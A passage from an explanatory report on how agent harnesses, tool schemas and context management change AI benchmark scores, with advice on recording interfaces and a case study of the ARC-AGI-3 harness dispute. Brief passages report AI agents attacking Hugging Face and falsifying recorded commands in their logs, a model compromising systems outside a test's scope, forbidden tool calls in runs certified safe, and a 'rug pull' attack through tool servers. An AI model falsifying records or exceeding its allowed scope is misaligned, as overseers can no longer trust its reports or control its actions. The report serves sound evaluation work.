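Two other results need similar caution. When Hardy and colleagues pooled their nine benchmarks, they found no clear evidence that either models or harnesses were the larger source of variance. They estimated an 84% probability that harnesses differ more than models in which tasks they help to solve, so two harnesses with equal scores may succeed on different tasks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude that the harness explains more of the variance than the model in the τ-bench slice, at 2.9% against 0.8%. But with 180 single results, chance alone could produce shares of up to about 1.7% for the harness and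 1.1% for the model on average, so this is weak evidence that either affects the score.

The assumption that the model matters more than the harness is safest when the models are far apart in ability. When their scores differ by only a few points, the harness can easily matter as much, and only a crossed test on the same benchmark can show whether it does.

### A cheaper version of the experiment

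A fully crossed test is expensive. With eight variants, three models and four runs of 500 tasks, it would take 48,000 attempts, most of them on variants that turn out to make no difference or are obviously bad.

Liu and colleagues tested how cheaply an evaluator could rank their 32 schema variants for a given model. They compared several estimates with the ranking from all 2,748 tasks, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order:

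| Evidence about each variant | Correlation with the full ranking |
|---|---|
| How probable the model finds the correct calls for simple instructions, without real tasks | 0.52 |
| How often the model follows the schema on the same instructions | 0.57 |
| 36 of the real tasks | 0.72 |
| About 100 of the real tasks | 0.81 |
| 800 of the real tasks | 0.92 |

The simple instructions, which a program wrote from the schema, were a poor substitute for real tasks. Models often followed a calling convention on a single call but not over several turns. Thirty-six real tasks did better than a similar number of these instructions, so the advantage came from the kind of task, not the sample size. On four public benchmarks, 36 tasks also ranked the variants nearly as well as the full set of tasks did.

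These correlations are high partly because success rates differed widely between the variants. A sample of 100 tasks can reveal a large drop in a model's success rate, but not a difference of three points. If two variants give different results on 13% of tasks, as in the invented example, the 95% interval for the difference in their success rates would extend about seven points either way with 100 tasks.

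An evaluator can therefore work in two stages. A pilot with 100 randomly chosen tasks, eight variants and three models takes 2,400 attempts. The evaluator then picks the current default and the plausible variant that differs most from it, and runs both on all 500 tasks four times with each model, which takes another 12,000 attempts. Together, the two stages take 30% as many attempts as the full design. The second stage should use new runs for all tasks, including those in the pilot, because the pilot results influenced the choice of variants. The pilot has to include every model, since a variant that is harmless for one model can reduce another's score to zero.

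## Pinning and recording the interface

Repeating such a measurement, or interpreting it a year later, requires knowing exactly which interface the model had, but published papers rarely report this. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Baltes and Treude, 2026) examined 325 experiments with coding agents from 146 peer-reviewed papers. For 15 of these experiments, the papers gave the exact version of every harness; for 78, they listed the tools the model could call; and for 5, they gave a date. They named the version of every model far more often, for 238 experiments.

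Language models did most of the annotation and read only the papers, so some of the missing details may be in linked code. For 153 of the 310 experiments without complete version information, the source code of every harness was open or linked. But without a commit identifier, readers can't tell from a repository link which version of the code ran.

Pinning fixes a version or value before a run, and a record shows what the run used. An evaluator needs both because a pin can fail without anyone noticing.

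### What to fix and what to keep

A version identifier is enough if anyone can later use it to retrieve exactly the same thing. A commit in a public repository works, as does a container image's digest, which is a hash of the image's contents. A tag such as `latest` does not, because its owner can point it at a different image. The evaluator has to keep the text itself for anything that the model reads or that the harness assembles from several sources during the run.

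In the table, "strong" means controlled comparisons found changes of ten points or more in several models. "Some" means the evidence comes from few models or conflicts. "Weak" means the effects were small or uncertain when measured, or that nobody seems to have measured them.

| Group | Item | What to keep | Evidence that it moves scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model was shown | Tool definitions, verbatim and in order | Text | Strong for tool boundaries and argument structure, weak for argument order |
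| | Instructions on tools and formats | Text | Some |
| | Demonstrations | Text | Weak |
| | Tool-choice and parallel-call settings | Values | Weak |
| How its output was read | Call format, chat template and parser | Versions, and the template's text | Strong |
| | Rejection or repair of invalid calls | Version and settings | Some |
| | Constrained decoding | Setting and grammar | Some |
| What ran | Limits on replies, turns, money and time | Values | Strong for the reply limit |
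| | Edit tool and other tool code | Version | Strong for edit formats foreign to the model |
| | Container image and network access | Digest and setting | Weak |
| | Whether the shell keeps its state | Value | Weak |
| What came back | Error messages and their position | Text | Some |
| | Output limit, cut rule and marker | Values, and the marker's text | Some, mostly for extra work |
| | Checks on edits | Version and settings | Weak |
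| What was kept | Context policy and its trigger | Values | Strong for small windows, weak for large ones |
| | Summarizer and its prompt | Model version and text | Some |
| | Placeholders for removed text | Text | Weak |

Someone with time to check only a few items should take them in this order: tool definitions, call format and parser, reply limit, context policy, edit format. Tool definitions come first because the supporting experiment covered eleven models and changed only the schema. Edit format comes last because its largest effects come from a test by the developer of the winning tool. Items with a "weak" entry should still be included, since some, such as whether the shell keeps its state, take only one word to record.

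A version number does not fully specify how a harness with many settings was run. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a comparison of seven harnesses, lists exact releases, such as Claude Code 2.1.220 and Codex 0.145.0, and leaves each harness's default context management in place. Readers can look up the defaults of an open-source release, but for a closed one they have to rely on the vendor's documentation. Baltes and Treude counted 185 settings in Claude Code's documentation. Evaluators should therefore save the configuration in effect after the harness has merged its defaults with project files and command-line options.

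The definitions that the model receives can also differ from those in a tool's source code. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents in particle physics, can supply tools directly or through the Model Context Protocol. It adds a prefix to every tool's name when it generates the schemas, so saving the tools' source code would not record the prefix.

### A record for one run

Here is a record for one run of the date-parser agent. All the values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

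```json
{
  "run": {"task": "dates-017", "attempt": 2,
          "started": "2026-10-05T09:14:07Z",
          "requests": 34, "ended_by": "submit", "solved": true},
  "model": {"requested": "example-model-2026-09-01",
            "reported": "example-model-2026-09-01",
            "temperature": "unset", "reasoning": "high"},
  "harness": {"name": "date-agent", "commit": "8c1f0e7",
              "effective_config": "sha256:41d0...", "auto_update": false},
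  "shown": {"tools_exact": "sha256:9b7e...",
            "tools_normalized": "sha256:c2a4...",
            "instructions": "sha256:77f1...", "demonstrations": 0,
            "tool_choice": "auto", "parallel_calls": false},
  "read": {"format": "native", "constrained_decoding": "unknown",
           "invalid_calls": "return error", "invalid_count": 1},
  "ran": {"image": "sha256:e63b...", "network": false,
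          "reply_limit_tokens": 16384, "turn_limit": 100,
          "command_timeout_s": 120, "shell_keeps_state": false},
  "returned": {"limit_chars": 30000, "cut": "keep start and end",
               "message_texts": "sha256:0d95...",
               "edit_check": "reject repeated match", "results_cut": 3},
  "kept": {"policy": "mask", "full_turns": 10, "summarizer": null,
           "placeholder": "sha256:5ac8...", "hidden_at_end": 23},
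  "trace": "sha256:b81c..."
}
```

Each hash is also the name of a stored file, so two thousand runs with the same tools can share one copy of the definitions, and keeping the text takes little space. The largest file is the trace, which holds every request and reply, along with both the produced and the delivered version of each tool result.

The model has two entries because a provider may serve a different version from the one requested. "Unknown" means the evaluator looked and could not find out, whereas an empty field could also mean that nobody looked. The counts show which rules took effect. In this run the harness cut three results and had hidden 23 old observations by the last request, so both rules could have influenced the outcome.

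### Hashing the request

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and a change of one character gives a different one for all practical purposes. The evaluator should compute two hashes of the tool definitions $x$:

$$h_{\text{exact}} = H(x), \qquad h_{\text{norm}} = H(N(x))$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $N$ rewrites the text in a standard form. For JSON, $N$ can remove the spaces between elements, put the fields of each object in alphabetical order, and sort the tools by name. It must leave the text inside quotation marks alone, because a description's wording and an example's indentation are content that the model reads. Take three versions of one definition:

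```text
A   {"name": "read_file", "description": "Read a text file."}
B   {"description":"Read a text file.","name":"read_file"}
C   {"name": "read_file", "description": "Read the first 200 lines of a text file."}
```

| Compared with A | Exact hash | Normalized hash | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identical copy | Same | Same | Nothing |
| B | Different | Same | Only order or spacing |
| C | Different | Different | The content |

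A and B can have the same normalized hash and still be different inputs, since the model may read their parts in a different order. Reordering arguments had little effect in Liu and colleagues' schema experiment, so evaluators can usually treat it as minor, but they should mention it.

The exact hash is only useful if it covers the data that leaves the evaluator's machine. Client libraries often add default fields to a request, and a hash taken before that step will miss them. The record above has separate hashes for the tools and the instructions because a hash of the whole request changes with every task. If the harness writes the current date into its instructions, their exact hash changes every day. Hashing a normalized form that replaces the date with a fixed word solves this, provided the record includes the replacement rule.

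Nobody can turn a hash back into text, so an evaluator who kept only hashes would know that last month's definitions differed from today's, but not whether the difference was a comma or a missing tool. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, accept hashes in a public record but require someone to keep the hashed files. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) combines the two kinds of identifier in its release, which records the parser's version, the image's digest, and hashes of the prompt template and task list. A run counts towards the published results only if its record, trace and final verdict are complete.

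### How an interface changes without notice

Harness updates are the best-documented cause. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, found that five open-source coding harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. A week-long evaluation of the most frequently updated one could span 18 versions. In their example session with the harness Qwen Code, an update installed itself without any action by the user.

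They then ran 35 consecutive Qwen Code releases with the same model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The success rate did not rise significantly, though a change of a few points would have been hard to detect with only 50 tasks. Token use rose from about 391,000 to nearly 668,000 per task, according to Baltes and Treude's summary of the results. Drops in quality most often coincided with changes to context management and to the code that contacts the model. Every code change that the researchers identified as the source of a drop had passed the project's automated tests, which check whether the code works, not how an agent behaves with it.

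Pinning can fail even in a careful study. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) states that it pinned its harnesses, yet its Claude Code runs cover releases 2.1.259 to 2.1.273, with 2.1.263 for Claude Opus 5 and 2.1.280 for Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing those two models in Claude Code therefore also compares two releases. Readers can see this because the paper lists the releases. It also tabulates the other conditions that differed between harnesses and the check the researchers ran for each.

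Barbaste and colleagues compared the April and July 2026 source code of eight harnesses and found that rules for the agent's behaviour had moved from prompt text into configuration. An archive of prompts would therefore have captured less of what governed the agent's behaviour in July than in April.

An interface can also change between runs of the same release. According to Gertler and colleagues, Claude Code loads instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` from the project and the user, and can keep a memory across sessions. If the evaluator doesn't clear that memory, the tenth task may start with notes from the first nine. Each run should begin with a fresh home directory, and the record should list the files the harness loaded.

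Tool servers add another source of change, because the harness fetches the list of tools when it connects. In 2025, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer of the security company Invariant Labs described an attack called a "rug pull", in which a tool changes after a user has approved it but remains trusted. A harmless update likewise gives the model a new description during an evaluation while the harness's version stays the same. Running a local copy of the server at a fixed version prevents this. With a remote server, the evaluator can save the list at the start and end of every run and compare the two lists' hashes.

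For tools that a provider hosts, such as web search, the request often contains only a type and a few settings, and the provider supplies the definition. Anthropic puts a date in the type of its text editor tool, and the version dated 29 April 2025 dropped the undo command. The date makes such a change visible, but it covers only the parts of the tool that the provider chooses to version. The web pages behind a hosted search change even when the tool's version stays the same, so the evaluator has to save the results.

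Gateways and serving software can alter messages that pass between the harness and the model. The serving program that Woo and colleagues built can move a tool error into a new user turn. The harness's log doesn't record this change, because it exists only in the text the model reads. The feature is off by default, and the program reports each use in a response header. The researchers surveyed four serving programs and two gateways in October 2026 and found none that rewrites failed tool results this way. However, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore lets users install code that intercepts requests and responses, and the vLLM faults with Kimi K2 show that serving software can also alter a prompt by accident.

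An evaluator who serves an open model can check this step directly by saving the text or tokens after the chat template runs. In Woo and colleagues' program, the token-counting function uses the same text as generation, so its count reflects any rewriting.

Finally, the agent itself may interfere with the interface or the log. Gertler and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Some agents had found ways to make the recorded command differ from the one that ran, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small-scale falsifications. The program that writes the record should therefore run outside the agent's container and only ever add entries.

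### What common log formats leave out

Most evaluators already produce some kind of log. The formats below cover different parts of the interface, and none covers all of it.

| Format | What it captures | What the evaluator has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect evaluation log | Settings and package versions; messages, tool definitions, tool choice and reply for each model call | Text that the provider adds; tool output that the harness removed |
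| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | Standard names for the model, token counts, settings and tool calls | Messages and tool definitions, if the optional fields are off; cutting rules and context policy |
| Model Context Protocol tool listing | Name, description and argument schema of each tool | A hash of the list; changes that the harness makes before the model sees it |
| SWE-agent configuration file | Prompt templates, choice of tools, parser, history rules | The tools' code, the exact model version and the requests themselves |

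Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, comes closest. It logs model calls in its own message format, which it translates for each provider. An option adds the raw requests and responses, which are worth logging because the translation is part of the interface. When Inspect shortens a tool's output, it logs the sizes before and after but not the part it removed.

OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software, makes recording the content of messages optional, partly because it may be private. A log can therefore follow the standard and contain none of the text that the model read. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) points out that OpenTelemetry includes cached tokens in the input count while Anthropic's own figures list them separately, which can make one count twice the other for the same call. A record should state which convention it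 uses, especially if the run had a token budget.

The Model Context Protocol lets a server notify clients that its tool list has changed, but not every server does, and the list has no version numbers for individual tools. The server reports only its own version when the connection opens, and its developer can reword a tool description without raising that number.

A SWE-agent configuration file describes what the harness should do. It names the directories that hold the tools, so it is complete only with the commit of the code, and command-line options can override it. Because the file shows neither the commit nor the overrides, the record should also include the requests sent to the model.

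Logs can also omit failed runs. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular training and evaluation repositories, and none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the main score. In 31 of the cases they examined, the software dropped such runs without a visible count. If one interface causes more crashes than another, dropping the crashed runs hides part of the difference between them.

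### Proposals for disclosure

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, the position paper of May 2026, proposes that every benchmark submission include a Harness Card. Zhang and colleagues ask for at least these items, and they fill in a card for the most elaborate of the three harnesses in their own experiment:

| Layer | What to disclose | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Runtime, isolation, file and network access, time and step limits, how the evaluation starts | Docker, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
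| Tool | List of tools, schema style, selection policy, error format, errors that trigger a retry, whether the model sees each tool | Task-relevant tools, minimal schema, structured errors |
| Context | Size limit, order, compression, retrieval, lasting memory, caching | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps, search that returns five older steps |
| Scheduling | Agent loop, rules for stopping, retrying, escalating, delegating and rolling back | Three attempts, rollback of up to three checkpoints |
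| Observability | Logs, checkpoints, trajectory format, whether an audit is possible afterwards | Full traces, ten checkpoints |
| Verification | Parser, schema validation, self-checks, tests, detection of anomalies | Self-checks, full validation, anomaly detection |
| Governance | Permissions, limits on side effects, handling of secrets, human approval | List of permitted tools |

The card would be a large improvement on a bare harness name. Baltes and Treude object that it omits the harness's version, the date of the experiment and the cost. The card also records only the style of the schemas, not the schemas themselves. "Minimal schema" could describe several of the forms that Liu and colleagues tested, and their scores differed by tens of points. The paper's longer specification adds thresholds and retry rules but describes the schema in much the same way, so a reader would need the experiment's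 code to rebuild the tools.

The governance row matters in a safety evaluation, even if it may look like a formality in a coding benchmark. Gertler and colleagues report a preliminary result from OpenAI in which a model's measured tendency to compromise systems outside the test's scope fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with a production harness and system prompt instead of the research set-up. The figure comes from the developer and from a single evaluation, but a reader who knows only the model's name could not tell which set-up a reported tendency applies to.

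Three other proposals fill some of the card's gaps. One, from Gorinova and colleagues, would have leaderboards require the model, the harness version, a hash of the environment and the dataset version, plus at least one test that changes something other than the model. The four fields are easy to enforce, but a harness version without its settings leaves much of the interface unspecified.

Gertler and colleagues focus on change over time and ask for five records: what the developer released, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, any important changes during it, and the state at the end. The record of each change includes the old and new values, who requested it, and who authorized it. They drafted an example for Claude Code from its public documentation and found that Claude Code does not produce the last three records itself, so an evaluator would have to build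 them from logs and settings files.

Masters and colleagues propose publishing the runs themselves. Their "rollout card" contains the full record of each run, the rule used to turn the runs into a score, and a list of what that rule left out. If privacy or licences prevent full publication, the card lists what is missing and why. Others can then use old runs to answer new questions. In one public dataset about tool safety, Masters and colleagues found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe included forbidden tool calls.

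For a benchmark that stays in use for years, a change log is as useful as a complete description. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business software, versions its dataset, environment and harnesses and explains each change, partly so that its maintainers don't have to rerun every model after every small update. Someone still has to decide which updates are small, and running one model before and after an update provides some evidence for that decision.

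None of these proposals is binding. Laws such as the EU AI Act require technical documentation for some systems, but Gertler and colleagues found none that requires a common record of the harness. They expect pressure to come from leaderboards that require disclosure for entry and from large buyers.

### Testing the record by replay

The way to find out whether a record is complete is to rebuild a run from it. The model does not have to take part:

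1. On another machine, start the recorded container image and install the recorded version of the harness with its saved configuration. Ideally, a colleague who did not run the evaluation does this, using only the record.
2. Replace the model with a small program that returns the recorded replies one after another. If a language model wrote summaries during the run, the program has to return those as well.
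3. Let the harness parse the replies, run the tools and build each new request.
4. Compare each request with the stored one by its exact hash, and stop at the first difference.

The place of the first difference usually shows what is missing:

| First difference | Probably missing from the record |
|---|---|
| The first request | A tool definition, an instruction, a setting or a file that the harness loaded |
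| The call that the harness parsed | The parser's version or a repair rule |
| The tool's complete output | The tool's version, the container, network access or the shell's state |
| The text delivered to the model | An output limit, a cut rule or an error template |
| An older turn in a later request | The context policy, its trigger or a placeholder |

Some differences are harmless, such as those in times, process IDs and temporary file names. The evaluator can list these values in advance and replace them with fixed placeholders in both the recorded and replayed outputs before comparing them. For a tool that contacts a live service, the replay has to use the stored output, so it doesn't test that tool.

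A smooth run of twelve steps exercises few of the harness's rules, so the sample should include a run with a truncated result, one with an invalid call, one with a rejected edit and one long enough to trigger the context policy. Woo and colleagues applied a similar standard to their serving program, and on 270 test items the conversations it built matched those of their original study code byte for byte.

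A perfect replay proves that the record covers everything on the evaluator's side, but not that the provider still treats the requests as it did before. To check that, the evaluator has to rerun a sample of tasks with the real model and see whether the score stays within the usual variation between runs.

### When a vendor will not disclose

Vendors may treat a harness's design as a trade secret, and some of the interface is on their servers anyway. The evaluator can still narrow down what is unknown.

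If a closed harness lets users choose where it sends requests, an evaluator can save every request by running a logging program at that address, as Busch and colleagues did in their context experiments. This captures the tool definitions, instructions and shortened histories without the vendor's help, though the evaluator should check that the terms of service allow such logging. The only part still hidden is what happens after a request reaches the provider.

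Sending the same test request every day of the evaluation can reveal some changes on the provider's side. If the provider reports a different number of input tokens for the same text, then the template, the hidden instructions or the counting method has changed. An unchanged number is only weak evidence that nothing changed, because one sentence can replace another of equal length.

Scheduling can limit the effect of undetected changes. With automatic updates off, the evaluator should finish all the runs within a few days and alternate between the models or interfaces being compared. A server change halfway through then affects each of them about equally. If one model's runs had all come first, the change would look like a difference between the models.

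The evaluator can also ask the vendor to publish only hashes of its prompts and tool definitions and to show the text to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would then compare the text with requests captured during the evaluation, because a hash proves only that the text existed, not that the model received it.

If the vendor refuses this too, the report should mark the hidden parts as unknown and attribute the score to the product, identified by its name and version, the settings, the model name the provider reported, and the dates of the runs. The score can help someone decide whether to buy the product, but it should not appear in a ranking of models, because nobody outside the company can tell how much of it is due to the model.

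## Comparing scores obtained through different interfaces

Even two fully recorded scores may come from different harnesses, because careful evaluators can have good reasons to choose different ones. The right choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. Hardy and colleagues point out that the fit between a model and its harness is part of what the score should measure when someone is choosing a complete system to deploy. That fit becomes a source of error if the goal is to rank models.

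### Three designs

Let $s_{m,h}$ again be the score of model $m$ in harness $h$. An evaluator comparing several models can report one of three things:

| Design | Reported score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common harness | $s_{m,h_0}$ | Which model does best in this harness? |
| Maker's harness | $s_{m,h(m)}$ | Which company's model and harness do best together? |
| Best of several | $\max_{h \in H} s_{m,h}$ | How well can each model do in a harness that suits it? |

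Here $h_0$ is a single harness used for all models, $h(m)$ is the harness from the maker of model $m$, and $H$ is a set of harnesses that the evaluator tries with every model.

Models can rank differently depending on whether they are compared in the same harness or by each model's best score across harnesses. In the crossed study of four models and four harnesses on SWE-bench-45, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview led when every model used Codex CLI, and Kimi K2.7 came last. When each model's best harness score was used, MiniMax M3 led and Kimi came second.

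When two models are tested with the same harness, a difference between their scores can't be due to the harness alone, and the evaluator has only one set of code to maintain. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, originally tested every model on its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with the same system prompt and no custom harness. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, ARC Prize wanted the score to reflect the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who built a system for the task.

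However, the same conditions may suit one model better than another. DeepSWE-preview, for example, was trained in R2E-Gym and compared far better with Devstral-2 there. Even with a minimal harness, someone has to decide how the model writes an action and how much of the history it sees, so the ranking may not hold in other harnesses.

Adding benchmarks solves only part of this problem. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues doubt that harness effects average out across benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own undisclosed harness. Hardy and colleagues' formula partly supports this doubt, because adding benchmarks or tasks does not reduce the error that arises when a model suits a particular harness on every benchmark. An evaluator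 with the resources should therefore use two or three common harnesses and publish the ranking from each.

Testing each model in its maker's harness comes closer to what customers get, and the maker should know which settings the model needs. But this ranks products rather than models alone, because a company that puts more work into its harness gains points that have little to do with its model. Some open-weight models come without a harness, and the maker's harness isn't always the best one. Among the Terminal-Bench entries that Gorinova and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked 40th on the leaderboard with Claude Code and fourth with ForgeCode.

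Taking a model's best score across several harnesses comes closest to showing what it can do, so this is the natural design for evaluating dangerous capabilities. It is also the most expensive, and it inflates scores. Suppose four harnesses are equally good for a model and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the four scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the highest of nine would be about 2.2 points too high. If a rival model is tested with only one harness, its score isn't inflated in this way.

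Tuning a harness to the test tasks can distort a comparison more than luck does. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, in a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 game that the harness's developers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. To avoid both problems, the evaluator should use one set of tasks to choose each model's harness and another to measure the reported score. Every model should get the same candidate harnesses and the same amount of tuning.

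### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to ARC Prize's harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

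OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them. Its limit was 175,000 tokens, which OpenAI considers similar to the original limit because most of the text is game grids with one token per character. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. Both changes were tested together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

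The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set the 38.3% against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. But the two scores differ in three ways besides the model:

- GPT-5.6 Sol played the public games, while Opus 5's score comes from the semi-private set, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. In ARC Prize's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.
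- GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's harness and Opus 5 in ARC Prize's.
- GPT-5.6 Sol ran at maximum reasoning effort. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a short testing window meant that Opus 5 played ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that providers may not use harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every API customer can use, provided that evaluators clearly report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's two settings meet these criteria. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different providers creates a "potential parity issue".

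When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness has the same minimal interface for every provider, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management designed by OpenAI, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long conversations. The table shows scores on the semi-private games.

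| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

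The two well-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, scores differed by 36 to 81 points between the two harnesses. Effort greatly affected scores in the Standard harness but barely affected them in the Provider Adapter. One likely reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again at each turn, so it depends more on how long it may think. ARC Prize uses a single run, so small differences, such as the one between 98.6% and 99.9%, mean little.

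The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. It used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast on games that both harnesses solved at the same effort level.

### What each score supports

ARC Prize calls the Standard harness its "apples-to-apples comparison across providers" because every model gets the same interface. It also argues that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with this harness. Under the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 is better compared with Astra's 54.8% at high effort than with its 62.7%, though the two companies' "high" settings may not allow the same amount of reasoning.

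Even the like-for-like comparison may be flawed. ARC Prize caps a run at $10,000 under its testing policy, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as incorrect. Astra's best Standard run cost more than twice the cap. If the cap applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, part of its deficit could be due to the smaller budget.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with 99.9%. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's harness with two settings changed to match real use, not to target the benchmark. But the announcement's results table lists the 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from ARC Prize's plain harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol without a warning.

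OpenAI's table also reports each model's highest score at any effort level. According to TNW, the draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, the same as Astra's score at maximum effort. The difference from its highest score is small here, but in the Standard harness the choice of effort level would change the score by up to 45 points.

The 99.9% score is good evidence that Astra can solve nearly all of these games when it keeps its reasoning between moves, using features that any API customer can switch on. It is arguably also the fairer score to compare with those of human players, who remember their earlier reasoning. But it doesn't show how far Astra leads models that ran without their own providers' context management. The 62.7% score allows that comparison within the Standard harness, though it understates how well Astra can perform for a customer.

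ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote programs that planned routes and predicted the guards' movements. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the human testers had no code interpreter.

ARC Prize now promises to label each result with its harness, but such labels are easily lost. ARC Prize's summary table, *Results*, gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per release without naming the harness. It lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 two weeks later and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. A reader would attribute the last jump entirely to better models, although part of it comes from the change of harness.

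### Other published gaps for one model

People cite several other score gaps as evidence that the harness matters. The table gives the scores in percent. Zhang and colleagues collected the first four rows from leaderboards and developers' reports, and the last row comes from Gorinova and colleagues' list.

| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9 (SEAL) | 55.4 (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
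| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 58.6 (SWE-agent) | 72–75 (xAI's own) | 13–16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34 (HAL Generalist) | 68 (SWE-Agent) | 34 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12 (HAL Generalist) | 46 (SWE-Agent) | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench | 58.0 (Claude Code) | 79.8 (ForgeCode) | 21.8 |

Zhang and colleagues got the SWE-bench Pro figures through Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. SEAL is the benchmark's standardized harness. The Claude Code run may not have had the benchmark's original 50-turn limit, or the same budget or date as the SEAL run. The 9.5-point gap therefore shows how much two published scores for one model can differ, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Claude Code's interface.

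Zhang and colleagues compare this gap with the 4.9-point range among the six leading models in SEAL and conclude that the harness mattered about twice as much as the model. But they chose closely matched models, which makes any harness look more important.

The Verified Mini scores come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Zhang and colleagues also mention a gap of nearly 48 points there for OpenAI's o4-mini. Verified Mini has only 50 tasks, so a 34-point gap is 17 tasks, still far more than chance would normally produce. The harnesses probably also differ in purpose, since SWE-agent is built for fixing code and HAL Generalist, as its name suggests, for many kinds of task.

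These HAL gaps need checking against the original runs. The HAL data that Hardy and colleagues analysed cover 24 models in 26 combinations of model and harness on Verified Mini, so at most two models can have run in both harnesses. But Zhang and colleagues list gaps for three. The two teams may have used different versions of the leaderboard.

If the scores are right, they also show that a large harness effect can leave a ranking unchanged. Both models score 34 points lower in HAL Generalist than in SWE-agent, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 22 points in either harness. But comparing GPT-5's 46% in SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 34% in HAL Generalist would reverse the ranking.

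In the Terminal-Bench row, the published error margins are 2.9 points for Claude Code and 1.6 for ForgeCode, so noise can't explain the gap. Differences in reasoning effort might explain some of it.

### Before concluding that a model cannot do a task

A low score is weak evidence of inability until the evaluator has ruled out a poor interface. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks for what went wrong by having coding agents compare the models' reasoning with a correct strategy that ARC Prize wrote for each public game. This method can identify mistakes in reasoning, but it can't show why the model made them if the comparison leaves out what the harness removed before each turn.

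OpenAI's engineers read logs of GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar way and at first had the same impression, that the model "didn't appear too bright". They found the discarded reasoning only when they looked more closely at the harness. OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the harness, and even after its repair GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. The original score therefore reflected both a poor interface and a real weakness.

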